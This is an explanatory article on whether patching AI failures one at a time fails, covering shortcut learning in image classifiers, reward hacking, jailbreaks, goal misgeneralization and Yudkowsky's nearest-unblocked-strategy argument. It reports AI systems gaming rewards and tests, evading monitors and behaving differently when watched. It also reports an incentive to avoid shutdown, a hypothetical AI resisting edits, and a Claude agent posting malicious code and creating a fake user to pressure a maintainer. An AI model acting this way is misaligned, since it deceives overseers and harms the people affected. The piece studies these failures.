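# Does the whac-a-mole effect in shortcut learning predict that patching AI proxies one at a time will fail?

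## Shortcuts, learned proxies and patches

Shortcut learning is a common failure in machine learning in which a system relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people later use the system. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and researchers have many methods for making a classifier rely less on one misleading feature. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that several of these methods can reduce reliance on one shortcut but increase the errors caused by another. They named the problem after the fairground game in which a player knocks one mole down and another pops up.

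Some people read this whac-a-mole effect as a warning about AI development more broadly, where engineers also tend to fix problems as they find them. For example, when a model cheats on a programming test, or a clever wording gets it to explain something dangerous, someone fixes that particular failure. Whether the warning is sound depends mostly on experiments, but partly on vocabulary, because these failures differ in ways that matter for fixing them, and people who say that patching fails don't all mean the same thing.

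### Shortcuts and core features

A program that learns to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass may end up detecting grass instead. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that labels cows in meadows correctly but misses a cow on a beach. Grass is a shortcut, which many authors call a "spurious cue": a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in the conditions of use. The animal's shape is the core feature, the one that determines the right answer.

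Ordinary testing does not expose the difference, because the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to an exam in which a student who has learned the chapter by rote looks better than a classmate who has tried to understand it. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved. It had learned location, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.

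Which feature counts as core depends on what people want from the system. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a correlation between a feature and the answer as spurious, however strong it is, if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Water in the background of a photograph is a shortcut if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their looks, but it would be the core feature if the task were to sort the birds by habitat. According to the survey, models pick up shortcuts because training favours any rule that predicts the labels, and the shortcut is often easier to learn, or less noisy, than the core feature.

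A patch is a change to data, reward, rules or filters made to stop one observed failure. The obvious patch for the cow classifier is to give the few pictures of cows on sand more weight in training, until grass no longer helps predict the label. Other patches edit the pictures. Many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, carry a watermark. Li and colleagues found that classifiers had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a carton, so they stamped it onto training images at random.

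Real pictures contain many shortcuts at once, so two more terms are useful. Coverage is the set of shortcuts that the training data or edits have made uninformative. Salience is how strongly a trained model weighs a feature in its decisions. Reweighting the cow pictures adds grass to the coverage. If most of the cows also wear yellow ear tags, the tags remain outside the coverage, and their salience could rise, fall or stay the same after the patch. The whac-a-mole effect occurs when their salience rises and causes new errors.

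### Rewards and reward models

A classifier learns from labelled examples, while a reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses it for breaking the mug. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions, and training shifts it towards whatever earns more reward in the long run.

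Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. If a cleaning robot's reward rises as visible clutter falls, it can get the maximum reward by pushing everything under the table. The best-known real case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where researchers used the in-game score as the reward, assuming that a good score meant a good race. The boat instead circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

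The patch in such cases is a changed reward or a closed loophole, and the anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected show mixed results. One agent, rewarded for seeing new screens in Pokémon Red, got stuck beside animated water and flowers because the picture kept changing. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. In a hide-and-seek simulation, the hiders first won by running away across an endless plain, holding a wall behind them. The researchers fenced in the arena and added a penalty for leaving it, but later in training the seekers found a flaw in the simulated physics that let them surf on top of boxes to the hiders' shelter.

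There is no automatic score for a good answer to a question, as there is in a game, so developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score another model's answers. The model being scored is like a cook who never meets the diners and works to please a critic who has learned their taste from comment cards. If the dishes the diners praised mostly came with sauce, the critic gives marks for sauce, and the cook pours it over everything.

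In language models, the counterpart is often answer length or agreement with the user. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between aim and score as Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r* is how well an answer y to a request x does what the developers want, and r̃ is the score the answer gets. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the policy towards answers that maximise r̃ while r* goes down. A developer who notices that answers are getting longer but no better might patch the reward by deducting points for length.

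Training on programming tasks often combines several patches. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers graded the model's code in a separate environment so that its changes could not carry over into the grader, deleted project history that could expose the reference solution, and gave zero reward to passing solutions that a second model had classified as hacks. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, worry about such penalties because a policy that loses reward for detected hacks can learn hacks that the monitor misses. Current models still cheat. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon of November 2026 cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

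### Jailbreaks and misgeneralized goals

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to get through a neighbour's front door without a key, but agree to write a film scene in which a burglar explains the trick to an apprentice. The usual patch is to block requests of that type with a filter or train the model further to refuse them.

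People look for the gaps that jailbreaks exploit, often with the help of software, and some do it for money. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for tactics that jailbreak leading companies' models. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the rate was 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

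In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in a simulated world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties.

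The reward in that experiment was correct, which is why Shah and colleagues separate goal misgeneralization from failures in which the designers specified the wrong thing. When the reward is already correct, a patch has to change the training conditions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, and it usually ran past the coin when the coin was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

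Langosco and colleagues point out the resemblance to classifiers that use unreliable features. In both cases, something that correlated with success in training later stops correlating with it. "Learned proxy" is the general term for a stand-in for the intended aim that a system has picked up in training, whether that is a visual cue, a feature that a reward model scores highly or a goal. Some of the failures described so far don't involve a learned proxy. A bug in a physics simulator, for example, is a flaw in the environment that existed before training began.

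### Three meanings of "patching fails"

"Patching fails" can mean three things: errors move to another cue after a fix (displacement), performance in the worst conditions does not improve (the worst-case claim), or the sequence of fixes never reaches an acceptable state (the end-state claim). People easily confuse these claims, and the whac-a-mole image makes this more likely because all three are true of the fairground game.

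A model's worst-case accuracy does not necessarily show whether displacement has occurred. Li and colleagues built a set of car pictures in which the background and a nearby object each match the type of car 95 per cent of the time. Both cues match in 90.25 per cent of the training pictures, only one matches in 9.5 per cent, and neither matches in 0.25 per cent. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of cues it handles worst, which here tends to be the group where neither cue matches. Li and colleagues considered this too coarse for studying several shortcuts, and they also measured how far accuracy drops when each cue alone fails to match.

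In an invented example, a patch against the background cue raises accuracy from 70 to 85 per cent where only the background misleads, lowers it from 85 to 75 where only the object misleads, and raises it from 50 to 60 where both do. Some errors have shifted from the background cue to the object cue, but worst-case accuracy is ten points higher. If accuracy had instead stayed at 85 where only the object misleads and at 50 where both do, no errors would have shifted, but the worst case would be as bad as before.

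The worst case for jailbreaks is a persistent attacker, so the average success rate per attempt can make a defence look stronger than it is. Attempts are not quite independent, but if they were, a 1.4 per cent chance of success on each would give an attacker about a one in two chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries.

The end-state claim concerns a whole series of patches, so one comparison of before and after cannot settle it. It also depends on a standard that someone has to choose, because an error rate that is acceptable for sorting cars is not acceptable for requests about nerve agents. An experiment in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) shows why the end state cannot be inferred from the rate of displacement alone. One model attacked the lists of criteria used to grade another model's answers, and each successful attack led to new criteria.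 The attacker found a new exploit after the first repair in 247 of 293 cases, a displacement rate of 84 per cent. The repairs still raised the trained model's accuracy from 50.6 to 53.3 per cent. The honest answer outscored the exploit on 0.1 per cent of the affected tasks before repair and on 33 per cent afterwards, a large gain that left most of those tasks unsolved.

A single round of fixes can mislead in the same way. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) tested patches against cheating on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI agents. Almost every patch stopped the exploit it targeted, but some benchmarks, including the widely used programming test SWE-bench Verified, remained highly vulnerable to other exploits. Four of the more securely designed benchmarks then went through three rounds of patching and renewed attack, after which the attacking tool could no longer find a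 way to cheat on some of them. Evidence of displacement is therefore not evidence for the worst-case claim or the end-state claim, and each needs its own test in classifiers, reward models, training environments and jailbreak defences.

Pessimists hold that a patch leaves the underlying pressure in place, so a capable system moves to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the one most like the forbidden strategy among those the patch misses. Wang and colleagues side with the pessimists, calling ad-hoc patches insufficient. Optimists hold that patches add up, because each one covers more cases and leaves fewer usable shortcuts and loopholes for the next round.

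## What happened when image classifiers lost one shortcut

The evidence for displacement begins with UrbanCars, a set of car pictures that Li and colleagues built to contain two known shortcuts. Each picture has a car in the middle, a scene behind it and a second object to its right. The model has to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country ones include forest roads and field roads. Second objects include fire hydrants and stop signs on the urban side, and cows and horses on the country side.

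Each cue matches the type of car in 95 per cent of the training pictures, and both fail to match in only 0.25 per cent. The test pictures contain all four combinations of matching and non-matching cues in equal numbers.

Three gaps measure how far accuracy falls below ordinary accuracy, which weights each combination by how often it occurs in training. The background gap is the drop on pictures where only the background misleads, the object gap is the drop where only the object misleads, and the combined gap is the drop where both do. After standard training, a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had an ordinary accuracy of 97.6 per cent, a background gap of 15.3 points, an object gap of 11.2 points and a combined gap of 69.2 points. It was therefore right on only 28.4 per cent of the pictures where both cues misled, well below the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve.

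### Labels for one shortcut

Some methods for removing a shortcut require every training picture to be labeled with the value of the cue, for example "urban background". Li and colleagues tested four such methods with labels for only one of the two cues. A developer who has noticed one problem and missed another is usually in the same position.

Group DRO (gDRO) gives more weight to the combination of car type and labelled cue the model currently handles worst. Domain-independent training (DI) fits a separate output layer for each value of the cue. SUBG throws away pictures until all combinations of car type and labelled cue are equally common. DFR balances the pictures in the same way but retrains only the last layer of an already trained network.

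| Method | Labels given | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| gDRO | background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| DI | background | 94.7 | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| SUBG | background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| DFR | background | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Standard training | – | 97.6 | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
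| gDRO | object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DI | object | 94.2 | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| SUBG | object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| DFR | object | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

A negative gap means the model was slightly more accurate on those pictures than it ordinarily was. The two rows for standard training differ a little because the available labels were also used to decide when to stop training.

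With background labels, gDRO cut the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points but widened the object gap from 11.3 to 26.9. In the other seven runs, too, the gap for the labelled cue shrank and the gap for the unlabelled cue grew. The worst case was SUBG with object labels, which widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. These eight runs are the main evidence for the whac-a-mole effect, and most of the increases are far too large to be noise.

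The last column shows that the combined gap shrank in all eight runs. For gDRO with background labels, it fell from 68.5 to 56.5 points. Although errors moved to the other cue in every run, accuracy on the hardest pictures, calculated by subtracting the combined gap from ordinary accuracy, also rose every time. The gap therefore didn't shrink just because ordinary accuracy fell. With background labels, gDRO raised accuracy on the hardest pictures from 29.3 to 39.5 per cent, and DI raised it to 69.5. The smallest gain was from 28.8 to 30.7, for SUBG with object labels.

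Losing the background shortcut can make a model worse on some pictures and better on others because the shortcut is sometimes right. When only the object misleads, the background still indicates the correct type of car, so a model that has stopped using it makes more mistakes. When both cues mislead, ignoring the background removes one source of error. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives this pattern mathematically for a simple linear model. The DI figures fit the explanation well. With the background neutralised, the object gap (27.0) and the combined gap (25.2) are nearly the same, as expected if the background no longer affects the model's answers.

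Whether such a patch is useful depends on how often each combination occurs in practice. The published figures imply that, if all four were equally common, gDRO with background labels would have left average accuracy at about 75 per cent, only shifting errors from some combinations to others. DI with background labels would have raised the average to about 83 per cent. SUBG with object labels would have lowered it from about 74 to 64 per cent.

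It also matters which shortcut is targeted first. The background was the stronger shortcut under standard training, and three of the four methods ended with a smaller combined gap with background labels than with object labels. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in photographs with added watermarks. Models trained on pictures with their natural backgrounds did worst on altered test pictures, models trained with watermarks did better, and models trained with both cues fell in between. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut could make a model rely more on a strong one, although they compared different training sets rather than removing a cue from a trained model.

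SUBG and DFR balance the data in the same way but differ in how much of the network they retrain. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, narrowed the gap for the labelled cue less than SUBG did, but it also widened the gap for the other cue much less. With object labels, DFR widened the background gap by under 4 points, while SUBG widened it by nearly 45.

When the four methods had labels for both cues, the effect disappeared. None had a wider gap than standard training on any measure, and DI brought the background gap to 2.2 points, the object gap to 1.0 and the combined gap to slightly below zero. However, ordinary accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent to 91.6 for gDRO, 89.7 for DFR, 89.0 for DI and 71.1 for SUBG. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since a model that ignores the cues gives up hints that are right 95 per cent of the time. SUBG also had very little data to train on. Only about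 ten of the 4,000 training pictures of each type of car have two misleading cues, so cutting all eight groups to that size leaves around 80 pictures out of 8,000.

### Methods without labels

Developers often lack labels for shortcuts, so many techniques try to do without them. Some alter the training pictures without targeting a particular cue. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. On UrbanCars it narrowed the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but widened the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0. Unlike in the runs with shortcut labels, this displacement came with a decline in the worst case. The combined gap grew from 69.2 to 86.5, which left accuracy at about 10 per cent where both cues mislead. The likely reason is that labels based on area favour whatever fills most of the picture, usually the background.

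Other cases in the same comparison are much weaker. An editing method called CF+F greys out the car in some pictures and replaces its surroundings with noise in others. Li and colleagues count it as an example of the effect because the background gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0 points. But the same edits removed the object gap and cut the combined gap from 69.2 to 19.4, so it seems unreasonable to call the result a failure. The 0.7-point increase may not even be real, since Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Sebra*, give a standard deviation of 3.9 points for the average of the three gaps under standard training. Cutout and AugMix, two general-purpose methods, are also counted because of increases of less than a point.

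Other methods estimate which training pictures contain a misleading cue. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly, finds the pictures it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. This assumes that a model learns shortcuts early, so its early mistakes are on pictures where the shortcut fails. EIIL also starts from a briefly trained model, but uses it to sort the pictures into groups and then applies gDRO.

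The assumption may not hold when there are two shortcuts, because the model learns them at different times. Li and colleagues tracked how often a normally trained model's answers matched each shortcut on balanced pictures, where 50 per cent would mean the model did not rely on it. After one pass through the training data, the answers matched the background 82.6 per cent of the time and the object 60.6 per cent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 per cent.

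A first model stopped after one pass therefore mostly exposes the background shortcut, and one stopped after two passes exposes more of the object shortcut. The results followed that order:

| Method | Passes by the first model | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
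| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

Changing one setting, with the same data and method, switched which gap shrank and which grew. That is good evidence for the learning-order explanation, but the explanation applies only to methods that guess the shortcut from early mistakes. It cannot explain the runs where labels identified exactly which pictures had an unusual background. The combined gap again fell in every row.

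Alavi reran JTT on UrbanCars with a different training set-up, and it again closed the background gap but widened the object gap, to 16.4 points. Kappiyath and colleagues tracked standard training on UrbanCars and found that the model learned the background first, but that its agreement with the object and with the car itself then rose together. A method that looks for the second shortcut by tracking the model's training progress can therefore have trouble telling it from the core feature.

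Their own method, Sebra, uses the whole order instead of stopping at one point in it. It drops pictures from training once the model has learned them, which pushes the model on to the next cue, and ranks all the pictures by when they dropped out. A second stage uses the ranking to train a new model. Without any cue labels in training, Sebra reduced the average of the three gaps from 31.9 to 10.6 points, close to the 10.3 that gDRO achieved with labels for both cues. Sebra still used a small labelled set to choose its settings, as did the methods it was compared with.

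The clearest case of one shortcut replacing another comes from an experiment with coloured digits. In *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) separately coloured the left and right halves of the background behind handwritten digits. The left colour matched the digit in 99 per cent of training pictures and the right colour in 95 per cent. The researchers tested Learning from Failure (LfF), a method in which one network learns whatever is easy and a second network gives more weight to the pictures that the first classifies poorly.

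| Misleading cue | Accuracy after standard training (%) | Accuracy after LfF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left colour only | 27.5 | 98.6 |
| Right colour only | 97.1 | 4.7 |
| Both colours | 5.2 | 5.1 |

LfF removed the reliance on the left colour but produced an almost total reliance on the right one, and accuracy did not improve where both colours were misleading. The first network had learned to detect the left colour perfectly but stayed at chance on the right colour throughout training, so nothing trained the second network to avoid the right colour. The same paper introduced DebiAN, which keeps searching for new biases while the classifier trains. On the digits, DebiAN raised accuracy to 76.5 per cent where only the left colour was misleading and to 16.0 per cent where both were, and lowered it by only 1.5 points where only the right colour was. The improvement did not carry over to UrbanCars,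 where all three gaps stayed within a point of those under standard training.

### Watermarks, textures and backgrounds in ImageNet

Researchers planted the shortcuts in the cars and the digits. To study shortcuts that had arisen by accident, Li and colleagues used ImageNet's watermarked carton pictures. None of the carton pictures in the standard test set has a watermark. The team made ImageNet-W by laying a semi-transparent watermark over every test picture. On this new test, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

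They then compared patches for three shortcuts: the watermark, surface texture and the background. Each patch edited the training pictures. The watermark patch added random watermarks, the texture patch repainted pictures in other styles, and the background patch pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes. For this comparison they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. They separately tested models pretrained on web-scale data.

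The table gives the results in percentage points, and lower is better for every measure. The watermark gap is the accuracy lost when the watermark appears, and the carton gain is how much the watermark raises accuracy on cartons. Two texture tests measure the accuracy lost on restyled pictures and on renditions such as drawings. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between objects on backgrounds from their own class and objects on random backgrounds.

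| Training | Watermark gap | Carton gain | Restyled gap | Rendition gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.40 | 30 | 69.43 | 56.22 | 5.19 |
| Watermark edits | 5.78 | 14 | 69.31 | 56.22 | 5.34 |
| Texture edits | 25.93 | 36 | 63.99 | 53.24 | 5.66 |
| Background edits | 25.01 | 36 | 68.41 | 54.51 | 4.67 |

Every patch made at least one other measure worse, and so did all the methods without targeted edits, which is why the paper presents the effect as general. But most of the increases are tiny. Watermark edits cut the watermark gap by almost 20 points and widened the background gap by 0.15 points. Texture edits widened the watermark gap by about half a point. The carton gain rose more, from 30 points to 36, but ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so six points is three pictures. For background edits, the two watermark measures disagree, since the carton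 gain grew while the overall watermark gap shrank slightly.

A real effect could plausibly occur here regardless of learning order, because each edit weakens one cue and preserves another. Restyling a picture scrambles its textures but leaves the watermark's lettering readable, and sometimes makes it stand out more. Pasting a carton onto a new background also leaves the watermark in place, because it lies across the carton. The clearest increase in the comparison came from EIIL, which widened the watermark gap from 25.4 to 33.5 points, though it also lost nearly 5 points of ordinary accuracy and reduced the carton gain.

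On a fair reading, the ImageNet results establish that the classifiers rely on several shortcuts, and show that patching one usually leaves the others in place. They are much weaker evidence that a patch makes the others substantially worse. The best support for that claim is still the UrbanCars runs that used labels for one cue.

### Removing known shortcuts together

Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble. It requires a list of the shortcuts and a type of edit for each one, but no labels for which pictures contain which cue. One network extracts features from all the pictures and feeds them to several last layers. One of these layers learns from the original pictures, and each of the others learns from pictures with one type of edit. Another classifier estimates which type of edited picture a new picture most resembles and weights the layers' answers accordingly.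 For a picture with an odd texture, for example, the layer that learned from restyled pictures gets most of the weight.

The layers are separate because the edits can work against each other, as when restyling makes a watermark more prominent. On UrbanCars, where the edits swapped backgrounds and objects between the two types of car, the method reduced the background gap to 2.1 points, the object gap to 2.7 and the combined gap to 5.9. Ordinary accuracy was 96.7 per cent, less than a point below standard training. This was a much better trade-off between smaller gaps and ordinary accuracy than the methods with labels for both cues had achieved.

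On ImageNet it improved all five measures at once. The watermark gap was 6.18 points, the carton gain was 10, the restyled gap was 61.00, the rendition gap was 54.89 and the background gap was 3.82. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.39 to 76.25 per cent.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from covering many shortcuts at once. In a simpler version, the team trained a single last layer on all the edited pictures together, and it also beat standard training on all five measures. Its watermark gap was 6.71, its carton gain 18, its restyled gap 66.81, its rendition gap 52.55 and its background gap 5.08. The full ensemble did better than this single layer on four of the five. But when the team kept the separate layers and simply averaged their answers, the carton gain went back up to 36.

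Both versions depend on someone having already found the shortcuts. The team knew the two in UrbanCars because they had put them there, and they had a test and an edit ready for each of the three in ImageNet. A shortcut that nobody has identified gets no edit and no layer of its own, and the method could increase reliance on it, just as a patch for a single shortcut can.

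## The case that patching one failure at a time will fail

A patch covers only the failures that someone has found, and pessimists think this limitation becomes more serious as AI systems become more capable. Their best-known argument is older than the classifier experiments and does not rely on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, made it in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas.

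### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a system picks whichever option scores highest by some criterion, and its top choice, X, is something the developers don't want. They add a penalty meant to rule X out, and the system then picks the highest-scoring option that escapes the penalty. Whatever made X score well probably makes similar options score well too, so the new choice is likely to be X′, the option most like X that the penalty misses.

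For example, a system that scores plans by how much happiness they produce might give 90 points to injecting people with heroin, 88 to injecting them with cocaine and 10 to telling them jokes. A 100-point penalty on heroin lowers its score to −10 but leaves the others unchanged, so cocaine now scores highest. Jokes rank first only after the developers have penalised every plan that scores more than 10.

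Yudkowsky's own example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the rubbish. This encourages the programmers to make it more capable, which brings new plans within its reach. Each time they notice a bad plan, they penalise it before the AI can carry it out:

| The AI's plan | What the programmers penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
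| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the list of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will, with an exception for the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
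| Run advertisements to persuade people to take heroin | AIs persuading humans to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, then look after the twitching bodies | Nothing, because the programmers can no longer edit the AI against its will |

After the sixth patch, the AI goes back to helping landladies, and all seems well until it becomes more capable again. In Yudkowsky's general version of the story, behaviour looks acceptable after each patch, and a near copy of the old plan appears only when the AI has more options, so a test straight after the patch would find nothing wrong. The UrbanCars errors, by contrast, moved as soon as the researchers retrained the model, even though it had not become more capable.

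The programmers in this story have the advantage of seeing almost every plan in advance, and of working with an AI that neither deceives them nor resists editing until the end. Yudkowsky grants that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking unfamiliar plans with its users and let them change its goals, but he would not want to rely on that.

### When the argument applies

Yudkowsky expects this problem under three conditions. The first is that the system is searching. The obvious case is an agent that chooses actions by their consequences, but any search qualifies if it can find a similar option that meets the same criterion when one option is blocked.

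The setting must also have too many options near X for anyone to check them all. Tic-tac-toe is too simple, because if a program's goal penalises playing in the centre, someone can check that none of the other eight squares works almost like the centre. Nobody can check every chemical or trick that might stand in for heroin.

Finally, the developers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but programmers can define a won game exactly, so they don't have to keep patching how the program plays. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary early program that keeps moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board for some strange reason. If the programmers forbid that move, the program may well move the queen to the left-hand edge instead.

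The condition about value is the most disputed. To most people, "make us happy, but not in some weird, worthless way" sounds like a simple instruction. Yudkowsky compares it with the word "poisonous", which seems like a single idea to humans but covers a very complicated set of molecules. He therefore doubts that examples labelled "not what we meant" would teach a system everything it should avoid. Optimists reply that a system that learns a general rule from a few patches doesn't need a patch for every case. Yudkowsky would rather have an AI work within approved kinds of plan than choose any plan that isn't on a list of bans.

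A companion article, *Patch resistant*, calls such problems patch-resistant, meaning that most simple fixes would only make them reappear somewhere else. The term is relative to what people currently know how to do, and it does not mean that a problem is unsolvable. Someone could believe that a system with a complete grasp of human values would mostly avoid the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem, yet still call the problem patch-resistant because nobody knows how to build such a system yet.

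Patch resistance can come from the complexity of what people want, but also from the fact that some plans are useful for almost any goal. *Patch resistant* gives the example of a shutdown button. A system can't achieve much when it isn't running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. A rule against one way of avoiding shutdown leaves that reason in place, and the system may find another.

### Eurisko and the naval wargame

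An early real case involved Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built at Stanford to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Lenat entered it in a national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game with more than a hundred pages of rules in which each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic ships. According to Lenat's *EURISKO*, the program simulated battles between fleets, worked out which design choices had won and used them to design new fleets. It simulated about 10,000 battles, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*.

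Most entrants in 1981 entered about 20 ships with one huge weapon each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and it won. Some of its strengths came from quirks of the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship.

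The organisers then changed the rules. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, explains one of the tricks they wanted to stop. Some ships had to stay behind the front line as fuel tenders, and Lenat's side used warships for this, swapping them with damaged ships from the front. The 1982 rules made swapping slower, but Lenat reports that the changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. Through one new loophole, a damaged ship could fire on itself and sink so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility. Eurisko won again with a new fleet.

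This is evidence that a patch can create loopholes. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on that, because in his story the alternatives already exist and the penalty misses them. The case is weaker evidence that a blocked search moves to the nearest alternative, because the fleets as a whole were very different. Most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. The self-sinking ship does resemble the swapping trick, since both get a damaged ship out of the way, but the ideas that carried over were more general, such as a rule of thumb that designs should be nearly, but not quite, extreme.

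Lenat doesn't say how many loopholes there were. The individual patches seem to have worked, since they nullified most of the first fleet's unusual features. Lenat also helped guide the search. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, but added that neither could have won alone.

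### Failures that nobody sees in time

The tournament organisers could at least see how Eurisko had won. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth wrote about cases where people can't see what went wrong. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives advanced AI if this loop works, so the cases to worry about are the ones where it fails.

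Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers may fix some errors, but they also make the software fail silently, which earns them the same bonus. Customers are no better off, and the executive can no longer see what needs fixing. Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings has the same effect, because people systematically overlook some mistakes and training rewards answers whose problems they miss. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceptive.

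Other failures stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and only decades of large-scale use could reveal the harm. In a hypothetical case, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage and shares the plans without asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Wentworth also mentions that capabilities might jump suddenly. The first design would then have to be right, since patching is no use after a failure nobody can recover from.

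None of this requires a whac-a-mole effect. Even if every patch removed its target without making anything else worse, the result could still be unacceptable because the most serious failures were never patched. But how well iteration works is a matter of degree. Fields differ in how quickly and reliably people discover mistakes, and researchers can sometimes reframe a problem so that they can test partial solutions. Wentworth's argument is therefore as much a reason to get better at detecting failures as a reason to distrust patches.

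Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, raised similar worries in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton regard the method as a temporary band-aid. It rewards a model for getting a high score instead of for helping, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task in a British government safety test. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable. This is the sort of response that Yudkowsky's argument predicts, although the maintainer was an obstacle rather than a patch.

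Christiano also warned that systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. A patch could then reduce failures more in tests than in use. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees it could rig a program's tests to pass, but does the task properly because it expects a grader to catch the trick. This would look like success to the developers, but the model might stop doing the task properly if there were no grader.

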